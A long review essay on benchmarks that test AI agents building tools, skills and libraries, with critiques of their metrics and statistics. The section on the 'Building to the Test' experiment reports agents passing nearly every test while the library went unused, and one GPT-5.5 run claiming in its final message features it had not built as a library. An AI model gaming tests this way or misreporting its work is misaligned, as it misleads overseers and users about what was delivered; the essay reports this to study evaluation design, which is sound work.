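|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid registry | 0.826 | 0.895 | 0.872 | 0.849 |
| Server starts and responds | 0.759 | 0.941 | 0.140 | 0.977 |
| Interface matches the original | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.912 |
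| Unit tests, ordinary | 0.281 | 0.421 | 0.084 | 0.448 |
| Unit tests, strict | 0.161 | 0.246 | 0.037 | 0.255 |
| Consumer's success relative to the original | 0.372 | 0.604 | 0.103 | 0.581 |

These figures come from the paper's main table. Some figures in the body text differ. For example, Gemini's strict score with the loop is 0.726 in the text but 0.255 in the table. The table is more reliable because, according to its caption, it was updated with the latest metrics.

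The loop helped every model overall, mostly by getting more servers to start. If a server that never starts scores zero, dividing the strict test score by the share of servers that ran gives a rough score per working server. This score was 0.26 for Gemini both with and without the loop. With the loop, GPT-4o's score went from 0.23 to 0.22 and GPT-5.1's rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The servers that started at the first attempt may have been the easier ones, so these figures may understate how much the loop improved the code. Still, the loop would plausibly fix crashes more often than wrong answers, because running a program exposes a crash at once, while a wrong answer looks like any other output unless the agent knows what the answer should be. Xia and colleagues also conclude that repair mainly removes early structural failures.

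The paper's main text describes the unit test score as the share of tools that pass, but its appendix defines it as an average of similarity. Half of the score depends on whether the output has the expected field names, and the other half on how closely its text resembles the expected text. If the right output is a city, Oslo, and a temperature of 3 degrees, a tool that returns Oslo and 23 degrees scores highly because it has all the right fields and nearly the right text. A tool that returns the right temperature under a different field name loses marks. The strict score of 0.246 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.1's tools passed a quarter of the tests, and it could overstate or understate how often they were right. The definition also doesn't cover what happens when a tool's name or arguments differ from the original's, so the mismatch problem may arise here too.

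There is a similar difficulty with the consumer's success. If r is the judge's score with the original server and g the score with the new one, the natural measure of relative success is g / r. The formula in the paper is

(1 − r) / (1 − g),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For r = 0.9 and g = 0.6, the natural measure gives 0.67 and the printed formula gives 0.25. When the consumer does perfectly with the original server, the printed formula gives zero however good the new one is. This may be a misprint. Either way, GPT-5.1's rise from 0.372 to 0.604 indicates that the loop made its tools more useful, but not that they were 60% as useful as the originals.

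Even with these problems, the fixed consumer is valuable. The same model attempts the same tasks with both servers, so a difference in its results should reflect the servers. But the consumer, Qwen3-14B, is weak by current standards, and a stronger model might work around faults that make Qwen3-14B fail.

### Skills that models write for themselves

A skill consists mainly of instructions, so testing one doesn't require matching inputs to a function's signature. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. A program checks the result of each task. Agents attempted the tasks without skills and with curated skills, which contributors took from public repositories or wrote from their own experience. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9%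 to 50.5%. This probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the agent first wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those.

| Model and harness | Pass rate with no skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
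|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The researchers identified three causes from the logs of these runs. Sometimes agents never found the skills they had written, spent effort on writing them that they needed for the task, or followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong. Curated skills also contained knowledge from outside the model. An agent that writes a skill before trying anything can only write down what it already knows or guesses, so it is not surprising that this didn't help.

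The size of the loss is less certain. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, across seven combinations of agent and model. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex on the 87 tasks and measured a loss of 4.6 points, less than half the figure that Li and colleagues report. The two teams used different procedures for writing the skills, which may explain the gap, but 4.6 points is only four tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, self-written skills raised the score by 2.3 points on the same tasks.

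Tan and colleagues added two more benchmarks, for 207 tasks in all, and let agents revise a failed skill up to five times.

| Model | Solved with no skill | Solved with the first self-written skill | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

The first versions made almost no difference, but revising them made a large difference. After each failed run, one model labels every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed, or irrelevant to what happened, and another model uses the labels to decide what to change. In the paper's example, a skill tells the agent to settle a total in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides it doesn't need to convert anything, and fails. A model that saw only the failure might rewrite a correct instruction. The label shows that the agent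 ignored the instruction, so the revision states more explicitly that the agent must convert to dollars even when all orders share one currency.

Some of the gain must come from extra attempts. The agent without a skill had one try at each task, while an agent with a revised skill had up to six and stopped at the first success. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent try would succeed at least once in six tries about 95% of the time, without learning anything. Real tasks vary, and many are too hard for repetition to help. An older revision method, SkillRevise, also had up to five rounds and solved only 105 to 128 tasks, so the labels or other parts of the new method probably contributed something. Tan and colleagues revised and scored each skill on the same task because they were interested in skills that agents use repeatedly for one task. Their results therefore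 don't show whether a revised skill would help with a different task.

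## Can agents build a whole library, and what do its tests miss?

A library is harder to build than a single tool because its functions call one another and must follow the same conventions. Researchers usually test whether agents can do this by removing the code from existing software and asking an agent to rebuild it, so that the original can serve as the standard of correct behaviour. In older tests, the agent receives the library's interface and writes the code behind it. In newer ones, it receives a description or a working program and has to build the rest.

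### Filling in a given interface

*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses 54 existing Python libraries. It keeps the names and arguments of the public functions, deletes the code inside them, and removes the private helper functions entirely. The agent receives the library's documentation and its unit tests, which it can run any number of times. The agent is scored on the same tests, so none of them are held out.

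One of the libraries is TinyDB, a small database with 201 tests. An agent that Zhao and colleagues built for the benchmark drafts the code, fixes errors that a code checker reports, and then revises it when tests fail. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it passed 27 of TinyDB's tests after the first stage, 38 after the second and 64 after the third. Another agent, OpenHands, passed 174, apparently because it tried different solutions to a bug instead of repeating the same one. OpenHands also had the best results when the benchmark came out in December 2024, passing 42.95% of the tests for 16 of the smaller libraries and 15.25% for all 54. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these experiments.

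One result is still relevant to agents that build on other agents' code. Zhao and colleagues designed their agent to write each file after the files it depends on, but it passed more tests when it wrote the files in random order (22%, compared with 17%). In dependency order, the model based new code on earlier files that contained mistakes, and this seems to have done more harm than seeing only empty functions that had yet to be written.

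### Building from a description or a working program

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent an empty folder and a document of about 18,800 tokens that describes a Python library. The agent has to write the code, divide it into files and make the result installable. The benchmark then runs the original library's tests, which the agent has not seen. In December 2025, the best agent tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, passed an average of 40.2% of the tests across 104 libraries. No agent passed every test for more than five libraries.

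Some low scores had little to do with programming ability. GPT-5 scored 21.7%. In 84.5% of its tasks, it never declared the work finished, often because it had stopped to wait for a user's reply.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in harness probably explain little of the rise, since Sonnet 4.5's score varied by only one point across three harnesses in the original experiments. Practice on similar tasks may matter more. The same paper describes a pipeline that turns existing codebases into training tasks much like those in NL2Repo-Bench. Training on these tasks raised a small open model's NL2Repo-Bench score from 23.8% to 46.4%, but its scores on four other agent benchmarks rose by only 1.3 to 6.8 points. A high score on NL2Repo-Bench may therefore partly reflect familiarity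 with this kind of task.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) replaces the description with an executable program, which the agent can run but not read, and its user documentation. The agent has to write source code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. To create the hidden tests, another agent ran each original program on many inputs and recorded the results, producing a median of 770 tests per program.

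| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Tests | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Interface, documentation, tests | The library's own, visible to the agent | December 2024: 42.95% of tests for 16 smaller libraries, 15.25% for all 54 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | A document describing the library | The library's own, hidden | December 2025: 40.2% of tests. Late 2026: 75.3% |
| ProgramBench | A working program and its documentation | Written by an agent, hidden | May 2026: all tests on 0% of programs, at least 95% of tests on 3.0% |

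Of the nine models scored on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.7 did best. Newer models may well do better, as they have on NL2Repo-Bench. The scores in the table also measure different things. A model that passed 94% of the tests for every program would score zero on both of ProgramBench's measures, but the same result would be excellent on NL2Repo-Bench.

### The problem with fixed names

A test of a library is a small program that calls the library's functions by name. One version of clirs, for example, declares a counted option with `Arg::count`, while another follows clap's longer form. Both may work, but a test that uses `Arg::count` won't compile with a version that supports only the longer form. To avoid failing a correct library, the tester has to specify the names and arguments in advance. But then the agent no longer chooses between the two forms, and such choices are a large part of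 designing an interface.

Commit0's prompt forbids the agent to rename functions or classes. Ding and colleagues say that agents in NL2Repo-Bench receive no signatures, but the benchmark's documents describe every class and function the tests use, including its arguments, and prescribe the file layout. The researchers used a program to extract this list from the original code, because a missing entry would make the task impossible. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes a pipeline that similarly checks each document against the names the tests import. Yang and colleagues therefore object that benchmarks of this kind never test design, such as which abstractions to introduce or how to divide the work between modules. This seems right about the interface, but an agent working on NL2Repo-Bench still has to design the implementation.

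Even a complete list doesn't remove the problem. Ding and colleagues found that mismatched signatures were still a common cause of failure, so a low score may mean the code is wrong or only that it has the wrong names. When they let Sonnet 4.5 see the tests, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Seeing the tests also helps an agent find real bugs, so not all of this gain came from learning the expected names. Tests can also reveal names by accident. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an experiment on successive changes to a codebase, in which visible tests for earlier changes revealed names and conventions that the next change's hidden tests assumed.

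ProgramBench tests only what a program does when it is run, so agents can choose their own function names and organize the code as they like. Yang and colleagues compared the human-written originals with the agents' versions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The agents' versions had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. They also had far fewer functions, which were usually longer. Missing features may explain some of the difference in size, since these versions could fail up to a quarter of the tests. Still, a program with a few long functions offers little that other code could import.

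However, the agents in ProgramBench don't design an interface for anyone else. No other code imports what they write, and they have to copy the original program's commands and options. A test of interface design needs a consumer that can adapt to whatever names the designer chose, like the agents that write programs with clirs. The consumer should be a different agent from the designer, which could otherwise write programs that don't use the library.

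### A perfect score from an unused library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table, a component that lets users sort rows or resize columns on a web page. The table was written for React, a popular framework for web interfaces, and the agents had to recreate it for another framework, Angular, as a library of reusable parts. The instructions explicitly ruled out a single large demo.

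The 222 tests run in a browser, on a demo application that is supposed to use the library, because a table has to appear on a page before anyone can sort it. The tests work with any demo that has the right pages, so they don't require particular names for the library's functions. But they don't show whether the table's behaviour comes from the library or from code in the demo.

The Microsoft researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result but not its code, and the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition left out this warning and some of the other guidance.

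After each run, the researchers examined four parts of the library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. They counted a part as bypassed if the demo did the work itself, either because the library had no code for it or because the demo never called that code. To check for unused code, they replaced the library's function with one that does nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after this change. In a Claude run where the demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

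| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed in each run | Parts bypassed | GPT-5.5, tests passed in each run | Parts bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 12 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 12 |
| Tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 12 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 of 12 |
| Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 4 of 12 | 222, 221, 221 | 10 of 12 |

In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the agent passed at least 221 of them while bypassing some of the library. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library, but in its final message the agent still listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had implemented. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never used them, and it produced a real but incomplete library.

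Access to the tests didn't always have this effect. Four of Claude's six runs with the tests produced a library that passed all 222 and that the demo really used. But none of these four libraries had its own tests or a manifest, the file needed to publish a package. Claude's three runs without access to the tests all produced libraries with both.

The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence than they look. Those agents wrote no demo, so they could only put the table's behaviour in the library. Ma and colleagues then wrote a demo for each library to score it. The agents that ran the tests also wrote the demo, so the comparison doesn't show that access to the tests alone caused the bypassing. With one task, two models and 18 runs, it also can't show how common the problem is. It does show that a near-perfect score is possible with a library that does nothing. Removing a library function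 and checking whether anything breaks is an easy way to detect this, and it would work with other libraries too.

### Designing a shared library from existing code

Another way to leave the interface open is to start with programs that already work. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave agents several programs that do similar things. The agents had to write one shared library and refactor the programs to use it, which means changing the structure of their code without changing what it does. This takes library learning beyond small programs. Because each program keeps its own tests, the agent can give the library any interface.

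A good shared library should make the whole collection simpler, but the number of lines is a poor measure of simplicity because it rewards cryptic code. Kovačič and colleagues instead use minimum description length, which measures how predictable the code is to a language model. If the model gives a piece of code x the probability p(x), its length is L(x) = −log₂ p(x). A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 to the length, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10, so a short but strange line can cost more than a longer, conventional one. The length of the refactored collection is

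L(library) + L(program 1 | library) + … + L(program n | library),

where "| library" means that the model has the library in front of it when it predicts the program. The researchers reject any version in which a program passes fewer tests than before, and then compare the new length with the original one. Suppose three programs have a length of 1,000 each. If a library of length 600 reduces each program to 400, the total falls from 3,000 to 1,800, a ratio of 0.6.

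In a small check, four of the researchers compared 19 pairs of refactorings without knowing their scores, and this measure matched their preferences better than token count did. A possible weakness is that a program may also get a low length by copying a library function instead of calling it, because language models are good at predicting repeated text.

The researchers' own method, Librarian, groups similar programs and has a model propose eight refactorings of each group. It keeps the one with the lowest length among those that pass at least as many tests as the original code. On collections of 30 short solutions to programming contests, using OpenAI's o4-mini, it reached an average ratio of 0.53. The libraries had about ten functions each, and programs called each function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. The pass rate also rose by 6.33 percentage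 points to 90.67%, partly because Librarian uses tests to choose between versions.

General coding agents did worse on the same collections. Codex with o4-mini reached a ratio of 0.83 and passed 74.16% of the tests. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 82.50% of the tests but made the code slightly longer, with a ratio of 1.07.

The agents failed completely on whole codebases of about 200 to 6,500 lines each. Claude Code planned the refactoring, and either Claude Code or Codex carried it out. All 17 results that Kovačič and colleagues list were longer than the original code, at 120% to 910% of its length. The longest passed every test, so the tests did not detect this growth.

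The logs show some possible reasons. Agents ignored their own plans or stopped before they had converted every program. Claude Code sometimes wrote and imported a library, but then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. This resembles the unused libraries in the data table experiment, and the tests may again be part of the cause. The original code already passes its tests, so an agent can pass them without changing anything.

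These models date from the first half of 2025, and models also wrote the codebases for the experiment. The agents did so badly that the researchers didn't try Librarian on the codebases. Choosing the best of several attempts might have worked there too.

### Carrying out a design and choosing one

Agents may have failed on whole codebases because they chose poor designs or because they couldn't carry out good ones. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations using 100 large refactorings that human developers made in 87 open-source codebases. The refactorings changed 92 files on average. The agent receives a detailed description of what the developers did in the instructed version of the task, but only a short phrase naming the area to improve in the open version.

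The researchers score the result with rules that detect patterns in code. Some rules match patterns that the developers removed, and others match patterns that they introduced. The score is the share of rules that the agent's version satisfies, or zero if the version breaks the codebase's tests.

| What GPT-5.2 received or did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Received a detailed description | 69.6% |
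| Received only the area to improve | 7.9% |
| Same, but wrote a plan first | 15.1% |
| Same, but wrote several plans, and a judge that knew the developers' solution picked the closest | 20.6% |

GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models in every row. It could usually implement a large design that someone else had specified, but its own designs rarely matched the developers'. The last row shows that choosing from more plans helped only a little, even when the judge was given the answer. This suggests that the model seldom generated the developers' design.

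However, the open score measures agreement with one team's decision. Another good refactoring of the same code could score close to zero, and Thillen and colleagues have no figure for how often a second human team would agree with the first. So the 7.9% doesn't mean that the model's designs were bad in the other cases. The changes themselves are better evidence of poor judgement. Some agents fixed a typo in a class name and ignored the larger problem around it. Others added a layer of code to keep old imports working, which avoided updating hundreds of import lines but left the old structure in place.

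## How can a library be judged by the programs agents write with it?

Researchers can give programmers a task to complete using a library and measure how well they do, instead of deciding in advance which design is right. They were already doing this with human programmers in the 2000s.

### Experiments with human programmers

Such experiments usually keep the task the same and change one feature of the interface. Ellis, Stylos and Myers (2007), in *The Factory Pattern in API Design*, compared two ways of creating an object, which is a bundle of data together with the functions that work on it. For an email message in Java, the two ways might look like this:

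```java
Message a = new Message();
Message b = MessageFactory.getDefault().createMessage();
```

The upper line uses a constructor, which belongs to the `Message` class itself. The lower line uses a factory, a separate class that creates the message. Experienced library designers had recommended factories for technical reasons, such as letting the library choose which type of message to supply. But programmers in the experiment had trouble with factories and took significantly longer to create an object with one than with a constructor.

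Stylos, Clarke and Myers (2006) designed a study to compare constructors that require an object's essential data, such as the path in `File(path)`, with constructors that require nothing. Requiring the data lets the compiler reject a program that tries to read a file without naming one, and the researchers thought it would also guide programmers towards correct code. Wilson (2011), in *Usability Implications of Requiring Parameters in Objects' Constructors*, gives the abstract of the resulting study by Stylos and Clarke, which reports that, to the researchers' surprise, programmers did better when they could create an empty object and fill in its data later.

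These effects can be large. In a small study in 2008, Stylos and Myers found that programmers worked between 2.4 and 11.2 times faster when a function was in the class where they expected it. For example, someone who has just created a `Message` in Java will look in the `Message` class for a way to send it, but the function for sending it is in the `Transport` class.

The results also depend on the programmers and their task. Microsoft's developer blog post *Factory design pattern and usability* reports that factories cause the most difficulty for "opportunistic" programmers, who like to create an object and then explore what it can do. On C2 Wiki's *Factory Pattern Considered Harmful*, one programmer discussing this research asks whether the participants already knew the pattern, since unfamiliarity could also have slowed them down. A pattern that hinders a newcomer may not hinder someone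 changing a finished program. O'Reilly's *Making Software* concludes that design patterns improve quality and productivity in maintenance, but leaves open whether they help in initial development. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment Using Moderator Variables* (2016) summarizes a later replication with 126 participants, which found that an elaborate form of factory and a simpler solution were mostly equivalent in maintenance.

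Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so library designers usually rely on other evidence. Zhang, Hartmann and colleagues interviewed 23 API designers for *Enabling Data-Driven API Design with Community Usage Data* and found that they got most of their feedback from bug reports and peer reviews. Another problem with human experiments is that a programmer who has solved a task with one interface remembers it when trying another. Researchers can test each interface with new agents that don't remember earlier attempts, and they can run thousands of them.

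### Fifteen libraries and 242 programs

LibraryDesignBench (Orlanski and colleagues, September 2026) adapted this kind of experiment to agents. It has 15 library-design tasks in four languages, each with 10 to 22 programs for consumers to write. The clirs and `site-plan` examples come from this benchmark.

| Language | Production libraries | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Python | pydantic (data validation), pandas (tables), uxsim (traffic simulation), fastapi (web services), simpy (event simulation), beautifulsoup4 (reading web pages) | 86 |
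| TypeScript | dompurify (removing dangerous code from web pages) | 22 |
| Rust | rapier (physics), clap (command lines), ndarray (arrays), tantivy (text search), chumsky (parsing) | 89 |
| Haskell | megaparsec (parsing), unagi-chan (passing data between threads), servant (web services) | 45 |

In the design phase, an agent has four hours to write a library, without access to the internet or to an existing library of that kind. The specification for clirs lists the features the library must support: commands, flags, options, typed values, the number of values an option takes, relations between arguments, and automatic help. It also fixes the package's name and file layout so that the harness can install the package, but the agent chooses the functions, their names and how they fit together.

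In the evaluation phase, a new agent receives the finished clirs library and writes one of the 13 command-line programs, such as `site-plan`. The tests run the program with various command lines and check what it does. They never call clirs directly, so they work whether the designer wrote `Arg::count` or something else. This avoids the fixed names that limit NL2Repo-Bench.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash act as consumers. They come from different model families and are less capable than the designers. Each makes one attempt at each program and must stop after an hour or $2.50. Tool-Genesis also used a fixed consumer, but a single model's coding patterns may happen to suit one library. Using three consumers lets researchers check for this, and the same three designers ranked highest and the same one ranked last with all three.

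A library's score means little on its own, because the same consumers might have done just as well without the library. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also have the consumers write all 242 programs under two control conditions, one with the production library (clap, for `site-plan`) and one with no library for the task. If a designer's libraries score below the no-library control, they have made the consumers' programs worse.

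The second control is fair only if every program can be written without a library. An agent first takes open-source code that uses the production library and strips it down to a small program. Another agent writes an equivalent program without the library, along with tests that both versions must pass. Library experts then review the problem, rewrite its instructions and strengthen the tests, and a second expert audits each review.

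### From a program to a score

A finished program gets a score based on the share of tests it passes, q, and its simplicity, s:

score = 100 × q² × s.

Simplicity compares the program with the reference solution on four measures. For each measure, the researchers divide the reference's value by the program's value and cap the ratio at 1. They then average the four ratios. The next table defines the measures and works through an invented version of `site-plan`.

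| Measure | What it counts | Reference | Program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines | Lines of code after automatic formatting, without comments or blank lines | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 for each function, each branch (such as an `if` or a loop), and each "and" or "or" in a condition | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1 for each branch, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it, and 1 for each "and" or "or" | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
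| Halstead volume | N log₂ η, where N is the number of operators, names and literal values, and η is the number of different ones | 900 | 1,500 | 0.6 |

The simplicity is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.6. If the program passes 90% of its tests, its score is 100 × 0.81 × 0.6 = 48.6.

Counting rules vary slightly by language, but generally an `if` on its own adds 1 to both cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, while an `if` inside a loop adds 1 to cyclomatic complexity and 2 to cognitive complexity. The statement `x = x + 1` has five operators, names and values, four of them different, so its Halstead volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. Orlanski and colleagues use several measures because libraries save different kinds of work. For example, a parser that accepts all four spellings of the site's name saves the consumer several branches as well as some lines.

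Squaring the share of tests passed gives priority to correctness. A program that is the same size as the reference but passes only 80% of the tests scores 64, while one that is 1.5 times the size and passes them all scores 67. Leaving out a feature can still raise the score. Suppose a version of `site-plan` passes every test with a simplicity of 0.6, for a score of 60. If the consumer drops a feature that a tenth of the tests depend on, the score rises as long as simplicity goes above 0.74, because 0.9² × 0.74 is about 0.6.

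In practice, correctness hardly affects the ranking of designers. Consumers' average test pass rate ranged from 84.1% to 86.6% across conditions, so most of the differences in score reflect simplicity. The choice of simplicity measures therefore matters more than it appears to from the formula.

### Why one library per designer is not enough

An agent given the same specification twice will write two different libraries, and one may be much better than the other. Orlanski and colleagues therefore have each designer write every library three times from scratch. New consumers write programs with each version, and the designer's score is the average of all the results. This produces 45 libraries and 2,178 programs per designer. At the prices in the paper, testing Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $433 for the libraries and $379 for the programs.

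Suppose a designer's three versions of clirs score 44, 47 and 50. The average is 47. If the researchers had seen only the first, they would have underestimated the designer by three points without any way of knowing it. With three versions they can estimate the spread. The sample variance is (3² + 0² + 3²) / 2 = 9, and the variance of the average is a third of that, 3. If the other 14 tasks had the same spread, the standard error of the designer's overall score (its typical error from chance) would be

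√(15 × 3) / 15 ≈ 0.45.

Multiplying by 2.04, from Student's t-distribution, gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 points. Most intervals in the paper are about that wide. They are approximate because three libraries per task are few to estimate a variance from, and Orlanski and colleagues say the intervals may not contain the true value 95% of the time.

The 2,178 programs are not independent pieces of evidence, because a single bug in clirs can spoil up to 39 of them (three consumers each write 13). The benchmark therefore averages each library's programs into a single score before estimating the spread. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of this kind of grouping on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times as large once he accounted for questions on the same passage being related.

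Miller also separates two sources of error in an average score. If an evaluation has n questions and a model answers each of them K times, the variance of the average is

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n,

where Var(x) is the variation in difficulty between questions and E[σ²] is the average variation between repeated answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to four halves the total variance, but no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

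The intervals in LibraryDesignBench cover only the second kind of variation, because they treat the 15 tasks as fixed. They indicate how much a designer's score would change if the researchers ran the same experiment again. They don't measure how well the designer would do with other kinds of library, such as encryption or audio libraries.

That uncertainty could be much larger. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 points above the production libraries, and the intervals make it unlikely that chance in the runs explains the whole gap. But if, as an illustration, its lead varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for libraries in general would be 10 / √15, or about 2.6 points, and a lead of 2.3 would not be convincing. The calculation follows Miller's advice to compare two models on each question separately, which removes the effect of some questions being harder for both.

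### Consumers who must use the library

The consumers in LibraryDesignBench behave unlike most programmers because they are instructed to rely on the library. Their prompt describes the program as a "thin adapter" around the library and states that the program will be judged on how little code it adds. Consumers must read the documentation, match each requirement to something in the library and, after writing the program, look for a library call to replace each function, loop or branch.

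Orlanski and colleagues do this to measure what the library makes possible, not whether the consumer would use it unprompted. Their tests of Luna with production libraries show that the effect is large.

| Condition for GPT-5.6 Luna | Score |
|---|---|
| No library | 33.3 |
| Production library, short prompt to use it and write little code | 37.0 |
| Production library, full instructions | 45.5 |

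The libraries' advantage is 12.2 points with the full instructions but only 3.7 with the short prompt. About 70% of the measured benefit therefore depends on giving the consumer detailed instructions for using a library, which an agent in ordinary use may not get.

This could change which designer is best. A version of clirs with a short, clear README might have an advantage with a consumer that looks at only one file, and lose it when every consumer is told to search the whole folder. Orlanski and colleagues varied the prompt only with production libraries, so their results don't show whether the best designer would change.

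### Which library do the problems favour?

The designers of clirs see two or three of the 13 programs that will count towards their score. Orlanski and colleagues compare these programs to the visible tests in a programming exercise. Seeing them gives a designer a realistic idea of how people will use the library, but also lets it write functions for those particular programs. If this added 10 points to the score on three of the programs and nothing to the others, the average for clirs would rise by 2.3 points, the same as Opus 5.5's overall lead over the production libraries.

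This is a greater problem for the comparison with production libraries than for comparisons between designers, because all the designers see the same samples, whereas clap's developers didn't write it with `site-plan` in mind. A separate score for the programs the designers didn't see would show how much the samples helped.

Other features of the benchmark favour clap. The problems come from real code that used clap, so they tend to need things that it does well. The reference solutions also use clap, in its most compact style. The consumers may also remember clap from training, which is the same difficulty that the C2 Wiki discussion raised about factories. Researchers could reduce this difficulty by giving consumers a copy of clap with unfamiliar names. Nobody knows whether the advantages on the two sides cancel out.

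Orlanski and colleagues also chose problems in which a library could save a lot of code, which makes libraries in general look more valuable. Many real programs read only one or two options from the command line, and clirs and clap would make little difference to them.

### Short programs and good libraries

The simplicity measures apply only to the consumer's program, so a designer could move special cases out of `site-plan` and into clirs without losing any points. When Kovačič and colleagues measured refactorings, they added the length of the shared library to the length of the programs, so moving code into the library did not by itself reduce the total. Ignoring the library's size makes sense for something like clap, which thousands of programs share, but less so for a library with 13 users, because someone still has to maintain it.

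Very small values can also distort the measures. A reference solution in clap's compact style may consist almost entirely of declarations, with no branches, so its cognitive complexity is 0. If the consumer's program has a single `if`, the ratio for that measure is 0 / 1, which limits the program's simplicity to 0.75 even if it matches the reference on every other measure. A second or third `if` doesn't lower the score on that measure any further. Averaging over 242 problems reduces such effects but doesn't remove them.

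A short program can still be unclear. One call with eight settings may take fewer lines than three plain calls but be harder to change. A few extra lines that name intermediate results lower the score but help the next reader. Orlanski and colleagues acknowledge that their reference solutions are not the only good ones and that the benchmark does not measure maintainability.

The score doesn't measure security or speed directly, though a very slow library can make a program fail a test that has a time limit. The lack of a security measure matters most for the TypeScript task, which involves replacing dompurify, a library that websites use to remove malicious code from text that strangers submit. A replacement could work in all 22 test programs, produce very short code and still let through an attack that none of the tests include. A consumer has no reason to notice such a fault, so the score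 would not reflect it.

The human experiments are another reason not to treat ease of first use as a measure of ease of maintenance. Factories slowed programmers who were using an interface for the first time, but in maintenance, programmers did about as well with an elaborate form of factory as with the simpler design. Every consumer in LibraryDesignBench is new to the library, writes one program and never returns to it.

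### A cheaper test for maintainers

Maintainers of an existing library ask the narrower question of whether their latest change helps or hinders agents. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* (2026) describes how the company tested this on transformers, its widely used Python library for running machine-learning models.

One task is to classify the sentiment of the sentence "I absolutely loved the movie, it was fantastic!" An agent can write a Python script that loads a model, prepares the text and converts the output into a label. After Hugging Face added a command-line interface to its Transformers library, an agent could do the same with a single `transformers classify` command. Both methods return "positive", so we can't tell from the answer alone whether the new command was worth adding.

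Hugging Face therefore also recorded the time, tokens and errors in each run, and searched the logs for signs of particular behaviour, such as use of the new command. It repeated each task with different models and with versions of the library from before and after the change. The agent had the installed package alone, a full copy of the source code, or a skill that explained the new commands.

The change helped large models, which used the new command and finished sooner when they had the skill. But some small models did worse with it. Qwen3-14B gave the right answer in 67% of runs with the package alone and 43% with the skill. On the sentiment task, it was right in every run with the source code and in none with the skill. According to the logs, it did worse because in 39 of its 56 runs with the skill, it either mistakenly tried to call `transformers` as one of its own tools or concluded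 that it had no way to run a model and gave up.

The post gives no confidence intervals. If the 67% also came from 56 runs, and all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 24-point drop would be roughly 6 to 42 points. The true interval is probably wider, because several runs share each task. The logs are better evidence here than the percentages, because the same mistake appears in them repeatedly.

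This approach needs no reference solutions or new libraries, and Hugging Face designed its harness to work with other command-line software. It is good at detecting whether a release has made things worse. However, the maintainers choose the tasks, and those in the post are small and have one exact answer. A library could do well on all of them and still be awkward to use in a program like `site-plan`, where features have to work together.

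The result for Qwen3-14B is also relevant to LibraryDesignBench. The benchmark's three consumers agreed about the best designers, but all three are stronger than the small models in Hugging Face's tests, and the main comparison uses the strongest current models only as designers. A library that suits these three consumers might confuse a weaker model or do little to help a stronger one.

### What a sound evaluation needs

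Neither method is complete, though each covers some of what the other lacks.

| What the evaluation needs | LibraryDesignBench | Hugging Face's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that require features to work together | Yes | Mostly single operations |
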